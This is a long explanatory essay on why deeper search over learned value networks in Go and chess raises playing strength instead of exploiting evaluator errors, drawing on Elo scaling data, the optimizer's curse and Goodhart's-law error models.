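# Why search against learned value networks in Go and chess improves play instead of exploiting them

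## What a game engine evaluates, how it searches, and why search might exploit it

Chess and Go programs that outplay the best humans combine a search with an evaluator. The search uses the rules of the game to generate possible continuations from the current position. The evaluator is a function that scores a position without looking further ahead. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this design to proposals by Claude Shannon and Alan Turing around 1950. Programs need both parts because they cannot follow every line to the end of the game. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a Go position about 250, and the possibilities multiply with each turn. People wrote the evaluator by hand in older programs, but the strongest current ones use a neural network that learns from the results of many games.

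A learned evaluator scores some positions too high and others too low, and the search relies entirely on these scores except where a line reaches the end of the game. Since the search picks the move that leads to the best scores, it should favour positions that the evaluator overrates. A longer search compares more positions, so it should find worse overestimates. The forum post *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* describes how this might look in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. If a position is lost but the network still gives it some chance of winning, moves that keep the weakness hidden from the network will score higher than moves that improve the real chances but make the weakness plainer. The poster offered this as a guess and thought another explanation of AlphaGo's behaviour more likely.

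The objection also has an older, statistical form. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013) points out that the classical search procedure treats estimates as true values, which it calls "a cardinal sin of statistics". Its example is board splitting, an artificial game in which look-ahead gave poor results even with a reasonably accurate evaluator. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar problem in language-model reasoning, where imperfect verifiers misrank candidate solutions and so obstruct the search.

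If the worry is right, strength should rise, peak and then fall as the search grows. A little search helps because it catches simple oversights, such as a piece left open to capture. After that the overestimates should take over. Suppose the evaluator badly overrates one position in 10,000, and suppose these errors fall independently. A search of 100 positions then has about a 1% chance of meeting such an error, a search of 10,000 has a 63% chance, and a search of 100,000 is almost certain to meet one. (Meeting an overrated position is not yet the same as choosing a move because of it.)

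This prediction usually fails. The evidence is given in Elo ratings, where only differences matter. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a win, so a lead of 200 points means about 76% and a lead of 400 about 91%. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small chess network and rated it at 1,658 Elo without search. Its rating rose with each of four increases in search, reaching 3,251 at 100,000 passes of the search per move. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the network of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, at 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Taken literally, that gap means the network without search would win about one in 200,000 games against the same network with search.

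*Rapfi* (2025), a paper on a program for the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, treats look-ahead as a way to reduce the errors of an imperfect evaluator. According to Plaat, the classical search procedure tends to enlarge errors in the scores, but deeper search rarely does harm in practice.

### The rules of Go and chess, in brief

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, where the stones stay unless captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Each side scores a point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds, and the second player receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points,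 with the half point preventing ties (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which many programs use, every stone still on the board counts at the end, even one with no hope of survival, so passing too early can lose a won game. A large group is often worth more than the margin of victory, so an evaluator that misjudges whether such a group will survive will often be wrong about who is winning.

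A player wins at chess by checkmate, which means attacking the opponent's king so that it has no escape. Players usually judge who is ahead by material, counting a pawn as one, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. But the side with more material does not always win, because a game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, if each side makes fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, or if the player to move has no legal move and is not in check. A defender who is far behind can therefore draw by giving the attacker no way to make progress.

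### True values and estimated values

In Go and chess, both players see the whole board and there is no element of chance, so every position has a true value, which is its result under best play by both sides. In principle, one can compute this value with a game tree, which has the current position at its root and branches for each legal move, each reply, and so on until the game ends. The rules give the value of each finished game. One then works backwards, giving each earlier position the value of the best next position for the player to move.

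Nobody can carry this out for full-size Go or chess, so an evaluator has to learn from something else. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that a position's score would ideally be the chance of beating a perfect opponent from there, but nobody can collect data on that directly. DeepMind instead had AlphaGo play 30 million games against itself and trained a value network, a neural network that evaluates positions, to predict who won. Its scores can differ from the true value because the network only approximates the results it learned from, and because imperfect players produced those results.

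A good record against other players does not show that such errors are small. The board game Awari is simple enough that researchers have computed perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that Romein and Bal used a database of perfect play to check two top programs that people had assumed to be almost perfect. The programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

### Alpha-beta search on a small tree

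Suppose White can play A, B or C, and Black has two replies to each. Scores run from 0 (Black wins) through 50 (a draw) to 100 (White wins).

| White's move | Evaluator's score after the move | Evaluator's scores after Black's two replies | True results for White after the two replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80, 30 | win, draw |
| B | 60 | 60, 50 | win, loss |
| C | 40 | 25, 70 | loss, win |

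Without search, White plays A, which has the highest score. Minimax, the classical procedure, looks one reply further and assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. A is then worth 30, B 50 and C 25, so White plays B.

Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer as plain minimax with less work. After finding that B is worth 50, it turns to C and finds that Black's first reply lowers the score to 25. C cannot beat B whatever the other reply scores, so the search skips that reply. In Plaat's example of a tree with a million end positions, alpha-beta needs to examine only about a thousand in the best case. For the same effort, it can look roughly twice as far ahead as plain minimax.

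Against best play, A draws and B loses, so looking further ahead in this tree turned a draw into a loss. The search did correct one mistake, because the score of 70 for A did not account for Black's strong second reply. But it then chose B because the evaluator gave a 50 to a position that is in fact lost. If the evaluator had given that position a 10, the same search would have chosen A. Search removes some errors and introduces others, and its effect on play depends on which happens more often and how serious the errors are.

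### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo Zero and its descendants use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows the tree one position at a time. Their network outputs a value and a policy prior, which is a probability for each legal move before any search. In each pass, or visit, as Silver and colleagues describe it, the program starts from the root and repeatedly chooses a move by a rule called PUCT, which favors moves with a high average score so far, a high prior and few visits. When the pass reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it, and the network evaluates it once. The program then uses that value to update the average score of each move along the path and adds one to each move's visit count.

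On the small tree, suppose the priors for A, B and C are 60%, 30% and 10%. The first visit goes to A, which scores 70. The second goes through A to Black's stronger reply, which scores 30 and lowers A's average to 50. The third visit goes to B, which scores 60, and the fourth goes through B to the reply that scores 50, so B's average is 55. B is now ahead and will tend to get more visits until deeper positions change the averages. C has had no visits. When the budget runs out, a program in match play normally chooses the move with the most visits. The mistaken score of 50 for the reply to B misleads this search too, although here it is averaged with B's score of 60.

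Earlier Go programs also played fast, random games, called rollouts, from new positions to the end and used the results as a check. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) states that its program uses no rollouts and evaluates positions with its network alone. Except where a game has ended, every score in its search tree therefore comes from the network that the search might exploit.

Averaging alone does not explain why strength keeps rising. In *mini-max with Policy and Value network*, Yamashita (2017) relayed results from the developer of the Go program HiraBot, who ran a plain alpha-beta search over a value network. Compared with playing the policy network's first choice, searching one move deep gained 40 Elo and searching six moves deep gained 556. The policy network also helped by limiting the search to its top eight moves at the root and its top four elsewhere.

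Developers usually state the budget of an MCTS program in visits per move. Braun prefers visits to seconds because a faster computer then finishes sooner instead of searching more. The usual measures for alpha-beta programs are depth, in moves ahead, and the number of positions examined.

### The programs

AlphaGo Zero (2017) plays Go using MCTS and a single network for both priors and values. It started from random play and learned only from games against itself. AlphaZero applies nearly the same method to chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go. KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, follows the same pattern, but its network also predicts the final score and who will own each point. Wu reports that KataGo overtook a leading open replication of AlphaZero with about a fiftieth of the replication's computation. MuZero (2020) keeps the tree search but replaces the rules used in it with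 a learned dynamics model, a network that predicts what each move leads to. Its search therefore relies on predicted positions as well as predicted values.

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, uses alpha-beta search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 2016 version searched 70 million positions a second, compared with 80 thousand for AlphaZero. That version used a handcrafted evaluator and won none of its 100 games against AlphaZero. Stockfish has since switched to a small neural network that is fast enough for alpha-beta search. In the Stockfish team's own tests, version 19 gained up to 44 Elo over version 18.

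### Misleading searches and hostile opponents

An imperfect evaluator exposes a program to two threats. The first is that the program's own search may choose a bad move because the evaluator overrates a position, as with B in the small tree. The opponent only has to play well after the mistake. If this happened often enough, and more often in longer searches, the program's rating in ordinary matches would fall.

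An opponent may also deliberately steer the game towards positions that the program evaluates wrongly. Such an opponent can look for these positions over thousands of games, far beyond those the program examines for any one move, and need not be good at the game otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained opponents of this kind, and *Analysing KataGo* notes that they won over 99% of their games against KataGo playing without search. Elo ratings are a poor measure of this danger because they average over opponents who seldom aim for such positions. A loss to such an opponent also doesn't show that the program's own search leads towards those positions, since the program might never have reached them in normal play. Extra search protects the program only if it finds the trap while there is still time to avoid it. If the evaluator is wrong about every position along the way, the program may not detect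 the trap until the game is lost.

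## How much strength search adds as the budget grows

### The curve in Go

AlphaGo Zero gained 2,130 Elo from its search, but that figure compares only no search with the full budget. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) rated several KataGo networks at different numbers of visits per move, using games among the networks. Ratings rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the visits, so each doubling of the budget added a similar number of points. A program that gains 200 points by going from 100 visits to 200 therefore needs 400 visits to gain another 200 points, and 800 to gain 200 more.

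The strongest KataGo network of the time gained about 325 Elo from 8 playouts per move and about 1,762 Elo from 512. A playout is a new visit made for the current move, so visits kept from the previous move's search don't count. Taken literally, a 1,762 Elo gap means the network without search would win about one game in 25,000 against the same network with 512 playouts.

Wang and colleagues also estimated KataGo's rating at these budgets on the scale used by goratings.org, a site that rates professional players. The world's best human was then rated 3,845. They put KataGo without search at about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With 8 playouts it reached 3,063, within the top 500 in the world, and with 512 it reached 4,500. They judged it superhuman at about 128 playouts or more.

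The logarithm makes sense if strength depends on how far ahead the program looks. If a search considers three moves in each position, looking one move further ahead takes three times as many visits, and 512 visits reach between five and six moves deep. Real search trees are much less even, with some lines running far deeper than others, but the relation between visits and depth is similar. A steady gain per doubling then means that each extra move of depth adds about as much strength as the one before.

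The curve is only approximately straight, because the gain per doubling varies. The table counts play without search as one visit and includes the small chess network that Braun trained in 2026.

| Program | Visits or playouts per move | Gain in Elo | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, strongest network of the time | none to 8 | 325 | 108 |
| The same network | 8 to 512 | 1,437 | 240 |
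| KataGo, network close to the original of 2019 | 1,600 to 80,000 | 834 (extrapolated) | 148 |
| AlphaZero, playing Go | 800 to 16,000 | 1,040 | 241 |
| Braun's chess network | none to 100,000 | 1,593 | 96 |

In KataGo, the first few visits add the least strength, probably because such a small search rarely changes the network's first choice. The figure of 834 is weaker evidence than the others because Wang and colleagues extrapolated it instead of playing the games.

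None of these measurements shows strength peaking and then falling as searches get longer, which one would expect if longer searches mainly found overrated positions. AlphaZero was about 1,000 points stronger with 16,000 visits than with 800, even though the longer search had far more chances to encounter a rare, serious error.

In Wang and colleagues' results, weaker networks gained about as much from search as stronger ones over the budgets tested. The curves of playing strength against search budget have similar shapes, and a stronger network's curve lies higher. If search amplified an evaluator's errors, the weaker networks should have gained less because they make more errors, and their curves should have flattened early or turned down.

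Search can also outweigh a large difference in network quality. Wang and colleagues matched the newest network, playing without search, against the much older network in the third row of the table, which searched with 1,600 visits per move. The newest network won 27 of 3,200 games. This is some of the firmest evidence in the paper because the two networks played each other directly, rather than being compared through other opponents.

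### Exchanging training for search in Hex

If a better network raises the whole curve, a program can reach a given strength either by training more or by searching more. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off with AlphaZero-style programs trained to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation let a program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search computation, until the search was down to a single visit.

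At that rate, a program with 100 times the training would need about 1/225 of the search. Whether extra training or extra search costs less depends on how much the program will play, since developers pay for training once and for search at every move.

Such a steady rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that search mainly exploits the evaluator. Within the range Jones tested, extra search improved play much as a better network did. But his boards were small and Hex has no captures, so the rate itself may not hold for Go or chess.

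### Chess and the effect of draws

Chess programs gain from search too, but the gains look smaller in Elo. Braun's network gained about 96 points per doubling on average, less than half of KataGo's gain per doubling between 8 and 512 playouts. Differences in the networks' size and training account for some of this gap. Frequent draws in high-level chess account for another part because, as Silver and colleagues point out, they compress Elo differences.

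AlphaZero's matches show how much draws can reduce an Elo lead. In chess, it won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo. In shogi, where draws are rare, it won 90 games against the champion program Elmo, drew two and lost eight. That is a score of 91%, or a lead of about 400 Elo, four times its lead in chess despite the eight losses.

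The same arithmetic explains why the gain per doubling falls as chess programs improve. Suppose a program with a doubled budget never loses to its former self. If it wins half the games and draws the rest, it scores 75% and gains 191 Elo. If it wins only one game in ten and draws the rest, it scores 55% and gains 35 Elo. Two programs that defend well will draw most of their games even when one searches considerably more. If chess is a draw with best play, as many players believe, the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. A curve that flattens for this reason is not evidence that search has begun to do harm, because the program with the larger budget still scores at least 50%.

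Silver and colleagues also gave AlphaZero and Stockfish increasing amounts of thinking time, starting from 40 milliseconds per move, and AlphaZero improved more. This was evidence against many programmers' belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better suited to chess. The comparison used the 2016 version of Stockfish, though, which still had a handcrafted evaluator.

### How well networks play chess without search

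A network can play very good chess without looking ahead. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) trained a 270-million-parameter network on positions from 10 million games. The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

Search still contributed to this result, because the network learned to predict evaluations that Stockfish had produced by searching. This training gave the network much of the benefit of search without requiring it to search during a game.

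The same network rated only about 2,300 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest this may be partly because people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, and the network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. A network that evaluates each position separately may score several moves as almost certain wins, with nothing to distinguish the one that makes progress. Even a short search can help by finding the checkmate.

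Braun's small network leaves more for search to add. Without search it rates more than 1,200 points below Ruoss and colleagues' network, and 100,000 visits more than make up the difference. (The two ratings come from different pools of opponents, so the comparison is only rough.)

### Why the gains are real

A program's own scores could not show whether longer searches improve its play. If search were exploiting the evaluator, a longer search would find positions with higher scores, and a researcher who measured progress by those scores would see an improvement even as the program's position got worse.

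Elo ratings depend on game results, and the value network has no influence over how a finished game is scored. Silver and colleagues write that in AlphaZero's games, the rules score the final position as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. A program that kept choosing positions its network overrated would lose rating points. KataGo's higher rating at 512 playouts than at 8 therefore means that it won more games with the larger budget.

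Resignation is a partial exception, because a program may resign when its evaluator gives it almost no chance of winning. If that evaluation is wrong, it decides the result directly. Testers can prevent this by making programs play every game to the end, as Wang and colleagues did with two of the Go programs they studied.

A mistake affects the result of a game only if the opponent can punish it. Two copies of the same network make the same errors in evaluating positions, even when their search budgets differ. If both overrate a certain kind of position, the one with more search may enter it and still win because its opponent can't exploit the mistake. These games can also exaggerate the value of search, because the longer search predicts the replies of an opponent that evaluates positions exactly as it does. KataGo's curve comes from games among related networks, so evidence from games against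 other opponents is needed to show how far it applies.

### What Elo ratings leave out

Elo ratings assume that strength is transitive. If A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 points above C, then A should score 91% against C, even if they have never played. Wang and colleagues rely on this assumption to compare KataGo with human players. They start with ELF OpenGo, another Go program, which won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. They assume that ELF OpenGo would win at least 90% of games against the best human, then use three other comparisons to work down to the strength of KataGo playing without search. They acknowledge that a 20–0 record only supports a win rate of at least about 83% with 95% confidence, and that the professionals were not all at the very top.

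Estimating a rating through a long chain of comparisons can produce large errors. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the human rating of AlphaZero with 800 visits by comparing it with weaker programs of known strength. The estimate was 3,813 using the Go program Pachi with 10,000 playouts, 3,419 using Pachi with 100,000 playouts, and 3,174 using the older program GNU Go. The highest estimate almost equals the best human's rating, and the lowest would rank roughly 300th in the world. The rating gaps between AlphaZero and these programs are too large to measure reliably. The 1,868-point gap between AlphaZero and Pachi with 10,000 playouts, for example, implies that Pachi would win about one game in 47,000.

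For this reason, the differences between neighbouring budgets are more reliable than the human ratings assigned to those budgets. The ratings at the bottom of the scale do have rough support, because KataGo networks playing without search ranked alongside some of the hundred best players in Europe on the online Go server KGS. Wang and colleagues caution that people play less seriously there, that some cheat with programs, and that they can play the same bot repeatedly until they find its weaknesses.

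Transitivity can also fail outright. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, all three will have the same rating after an equal number of games, and the ratings will wrongly predict even odds in every game. Wang and colleagues found a cycle in Go. The opponents they trained beat KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, and human amateurs beat the trained opponents. They cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that games such as Go become more transitive as players get stronger, but this cycle includes KataGo, one of the strongest players.

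Rising ratings therefore show that search makes KataGo better against typical opponents, but not how badly it might do against the opponent best able to beat it.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1, although the two sides did not play on equal terms.

Shin had a two-stone handicap in each game. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed in Lantz's *go lives*, explained that Black puts two stones on the board before White's first move, and White receives only half a point of komi. He valued this advantage at about 18 points. The time limits also favoured Shin. According to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns.

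KataGo won the first game. Morse said an unusual early move had led Shin to expect trickery. Shin played too cautiously at first, then felt he had to make up for it and started a fight in the centre he could not win.

Shin changed his approach for the second game and won by 4.5 points. He chose a long, well-known corner sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse pointed out that Shin had learned the right replies by studying with KataGo, while the program had to work through the complications during the game. KataGo came back in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. He played the endgame precisely and kept his lead.

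The third game was calmer, and Shin won it by 11.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), another Chinese report, credits the plan he had announced beforehand, which was to avoid fights and secure territory. Morse told Lantz that none of the games involved the known weakness that trained opponents exploit.

The margins suggest that KataGo still played better than Shin. Starting about 18.5 points behind, it made up 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third. Morse compared the 7 points with the value of moving first when White receives no komi, which is also about 7, but he did not believe Shin could have kept the third game close with that advantage alone. Shin was giving up points on purpose to keep the position simple, and a player with so small a lead could not safely do that.

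Three games also don't settle much, since two wins out of three are compatible with Shin having a true winning chance anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Morse estimated that FineArt, another leading Go program, wins about 90% of its two-stone games against professionals. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time, so Shin probably did better than a typical professional would have. But FineArt's games were casual and played at a minute per move, and KataGo appears to have played without its special setting for handicap games, which makes it look for complications. The match also can't be placed on KataGo's curve, because the number of visits it can make in 20 seconds depends on the hardware.

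Morse thinks KataGo is within one full stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. He thinks most of its errors lose a fraction of a point, too little for a human to notice, although it still occasionally misjudges whether a group will survive in a very complicated fight.

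## Ordinary noise and extreme mistakes in a learned evaluator

The worry that search will exploit its evaluator is a case of Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart. People usually state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. Two of them require only an imperfect score and a habit of choosing whatever scores highest. In the regressional Goodhart effect, the top option tends to owe part of its score to noise, so its true value falls short of the score. In the extremal Goodhart effect, choosing high scores leads to unusual cases where score and true value no longer go together. (The remaining two arise when someone acts on the measure and so breaks its link with the goal, or when another party games it, as KataGo's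 trained opponents do.)

Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes of the extremal effect. First, an evaluator may have learned a relationship that is approximately right for data like its training data but fails elsewhere. A value network has this problem when a search reaches a kind of position that was rare in its training games. Second, the relationship itself may change at some boundary. In chess, an evaluator that counts material meets such a boundary when the last pawns disappear. An extra bishop is normally a large advantage, but a king and bishop cannot checkmate a lone king, so that ending is a draw.

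### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the regressional effect in business decisions. It shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if each estimate is right on average. In one of its examples, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The choice does no harm, though, because the other two options are also worth zero.

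The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. In a correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report an average disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of three units, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time. Wrong choices are therefore most common when the options are nearly equal and choosing the wrong one loses little value.

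Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Goodhart's Curse* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion, with powerful AI systems in mind. An optimizer that searches a large space for high scores will in effect search for options whose scores are too high, and a larger space contains worse errors. It will also favour options whose scores are least certain. In one of the essay's examples, five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates typically off by $2, and another five lose $20 each, with estimates typically off by $100. Picking the highest estimate selects a losing action about nine times in ten.

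According to the essay, nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. The essay also gives a case where the curse does little harm. If score and true value follow a joint normal distribution and are positively correlated, picking the highest score is still the best strategy.

### Thirty moves with ordinary noise

Suppose a program must choose among 30 moves whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is a simplification, since the true value of a move in a real game is a win, draw or loss. The evaluator's errors follow the same distribution, independently of the true values. The evaluator is poor, since its errors vary as much as the true values do.

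Each score is the sum of a true value and an error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 30 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.04, so the top score averages 2.04 × 1.41, or about 2.9. On average, true value and error contribute equally to a high score, so the chosen move is worth about 1.4, half its score.

A random choice would be worth 0 on average, and a perfect evaluator would find a move worth 2.04. Choosing with this poor evaluator therefore achieves about 70% of the possible gain, although the chosen move's score is twice its true value. Even if the errors had twice the spread of the true values, the top score would average 4.6 and the chosen move would still be worth 0.9.

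Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for the curse with Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards what was expected beforehand. Here that means halving every score. This removes the disappointment but doesn't reorder the moves, so the program plays the same move. The correction would change the choice only if the evaluator were less reliable for some moves than for others, as in Yudkowsky's example.

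With more candidates, the top score overstates true value by more, but the chosen candidate is still better. With 100,000 candidates, the top score averages 6.2 and the chosen candidate is worth 3.1 on average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this outcome benign. The correlation between score and true value fades towards zero among the very highest scores, but the true value of the selected candidate keeps rising.

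### One wildly overrated position in 10,000

Now suppose the same evaluator also has a blind spot, again covering one position in 10,000. Each is clearly lost, with a true value of −3, but the evaluator scores it 20. Whenever such a position is among the candidates, it wins the comparison.

| Candidates | True value of the choice, ordinary noise only | Chance of including an overrated position | True value of the choice with the blind spot |
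|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.4 | 0.3% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 63% | −0.9 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | over 99.99% | −3.0 |

With 30 candidates, the blind spot makes almost no difference. The average result peaks at a few hundred candidates and then collapses, as we would expect if search exploits the evaluator's mistakes.

A test of average accuracy would miss the blind spot, which raises the average size of the error by only about 0.002, from 0.80. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for programs that pick the best of N candidates. A flaw confined to a small share of scores at the very top has almost no effect until N approaches one divided by that share. If the flaw affects only the top one in 10,000 scores, for example, N must approach 10,000. An evaluator can therefore do well on tests of average accuracy and still fail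 under a large enough search.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The collapse can also come from a single error distribution with a heavy tail, without a separate class of bad positions. In such a distribution, the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Very large errors are therefore rare, but much more likely than under a normal distribution, which has a light tail.

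The tail of the error distribution determines how strongly a high score supports a high true value. Suppose a move scores 6 and its true value is either 0 or 1, so the error is either 6 or 5. If the errors are normal with standard deviation 1, an error of 5 is about 245 times as likely as an error of 6, and the score is strong evidence for the better value. If the likelihood of an error is instead inversely proportional to its size raised to the power 3.5, an error of 5 is only 1.9 times as likely as an error of 6. With the same power law, the ratio drops to 1.04 at a score of 100, so the score is almost no evidence for either value.

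In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the effect of accepting only options that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises. If the errors in the scores are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average across all options, however high their scores, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, the average true value keeps rising as far as the options allow.

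El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculated a case in which true values lie between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law. Stricter selection first raised the average true value, then sharply lowered it to the unselected average. When the errors instead followed an exponential distribution, which is on the border between light and heavy tails, the average true value levelled off. They also estimate that with power-law errors, keeping less than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the correlation between score and true value is 0.99. In the example with 30 moves and normal errors, the correlation was only 0.71, but taking the single best score still helped.

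Gui and colleagues ran simulations with up to 512 candidates and found the same three patterns. The heaviest-tailed errors they tried produced a downturn at every level of correlation. With a milder tail, the curve was still rising at 512, although their theory shows that it must eventually fall. A rising curve therefore doesn't prove that the next increase in search will help. Likewise, the Elo curves of Go and chess programs don't prove that more search will help beyond the budgets people have tested.

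The tail also affects how much adding candidates can inflate the score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a class of moderately heavy tails, the score of the best of n candidates grows at most as a power of log n. This rules out the most extreme inflation, but the true value may still fall as the score slowly rises.

Most of these results assume that errors are independent of true value, and outcomes can be worse when they are not. Gui and colleagues show that even with normally distributed errors, selection can do worse than choosing at random if the errors vary most for the worst options. In one simulation where this happened, the evaluator still ranked pairs of options correctly about 83% of the time. Majka and El-Mhamdi built a heavy-tailed example in which the largest errors occur mainly among the least valuable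 options, and selection drives true value to its minimum. Oddly, this happens faster when the tail is lighter. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which options have the large errors as well as the shape of the tail.

### Which picture fits chess and Go

A value network's score usually has a fixed range, such as 0 to 1 for the chance of winning, which rules out outliers like a score of 20 when most scores are between −3 and 3. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded quantity cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, though it may behave as if it were over its range. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), a paper on choosing among language-model outputs, uses "heavy tail" on a bounded scale to mean that many options score near the maximum. For a game program, the danger is that some of the positions scored near the maximum are actually lost.

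Errors on such a scale must also depend on the true value, because any error on a certainly lost position is an overestimate and any error on a certainly won position is an underestimate.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer a model that suits this situation better. They studied language-model answers that are either right or wrong, much as a Go position is either won or lost. Picking the highest score succeeds if the best-scoring right answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. With few candidates, the averages of the two groups matter most. With many candidates, the group whose scores spread more widely wins, even if its average is lower. For normally distributed scores, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

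n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of right and wrong answers and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. The formula applies when right answers have the higher average and wrong answers the wider spread.

Small differences in spread greatly change the number of candidates at which wrong answers catch up. If right answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1, wrong answers catch up at about 3,000 candidates when their standard deviation is 1.25, and at about seven when it is 1.5. An evaluator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much search it can withstand.

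Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, measured how much an evaluator's scores for winning and losing chess positions overlap. They collected about 100,000 positions from random play and 100,000 from strong play, all ten plies (moves by one side) into the game. They recorded the score that Stockfish 13 gave each position without search, then used a 20-ply Stockfish search to decide which side was really ahead. The scores of winning and losing positions overlapped, whereas a perfect evaluator would have scored every winning position above every losing one. The overlap was greater for positions from strong play, and neither set of scores followed a normal distribution.

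The overlap makes the evaluator look worse than it is. Strong players are usually close to level after ten plies, so many of these positions are probably draws, and a slight disagreement about who is ahead hardly matters. But the test also misses some errors, because a deep search uses the same evaluator at the ends of its lines. If Stockfish misjudges a whole class of positions, both evaluations may be wrong in the same way, and no error appears. The histograms also don't show how often a badly lost position gets one of the very highest scores, which is what matters most for a long search.

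Checking a value network's calibration also would not show whether its mistakes are random or systematic. A network is calibrated if the positions it gives a 95% chance of winning are won 95% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose it gives 1,000 positions a 95% chance and 950 are won. The network is perfectly calibrated at that level, but the 50 losses may be scattered at random or may all contain the same kind of doomed group. In the second case, the network will be wrong nearly every time a search or an opponent reaches such a group.

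Chess and Go evaluators make both ordinary small errors and extreme mistakes. According to Morse, KataGo's mistakes are mostly tiny but occasionally serious, and its losses to trained opponents reveal blind spots in its network.

A small average error therefore cannot explain why search helps, because a dangerous blind spot would barely change the average. Braun's chess network kept gaining strength up to 100,000 visits, far beyond the point where the choice in the table turns bad. Its serious errors may be much rarer than one in 10,000. But the table also assumes that a program gets whichever position scores highest. In a real game, the opponent chooses every second move and can often avoid an overrated position or refute it.

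## How evaluation errors travel up a search tree

Suppose White is choosing between move A, which is sound, and move B, which wins a pawn but lets Black trap White's queen. Scores again run from 0 to 100, with higher scores better for White. The evaluator misses the threat to the queen, so it overrates the position after B.

| White's move | Evaluator's score after the move | Scores after Black's three replies | Minimax value |
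|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 60, 52, 58 | 52 |
| B | 80 | 78, 74, 15 | 15 |

Without search, White plays B. A search that looks one reply further reaches the position where the queen has no escape, and the evaluator scores that position correctly. Black will choose this reply, so the value of B falls from 80 to 15 and White plays A.

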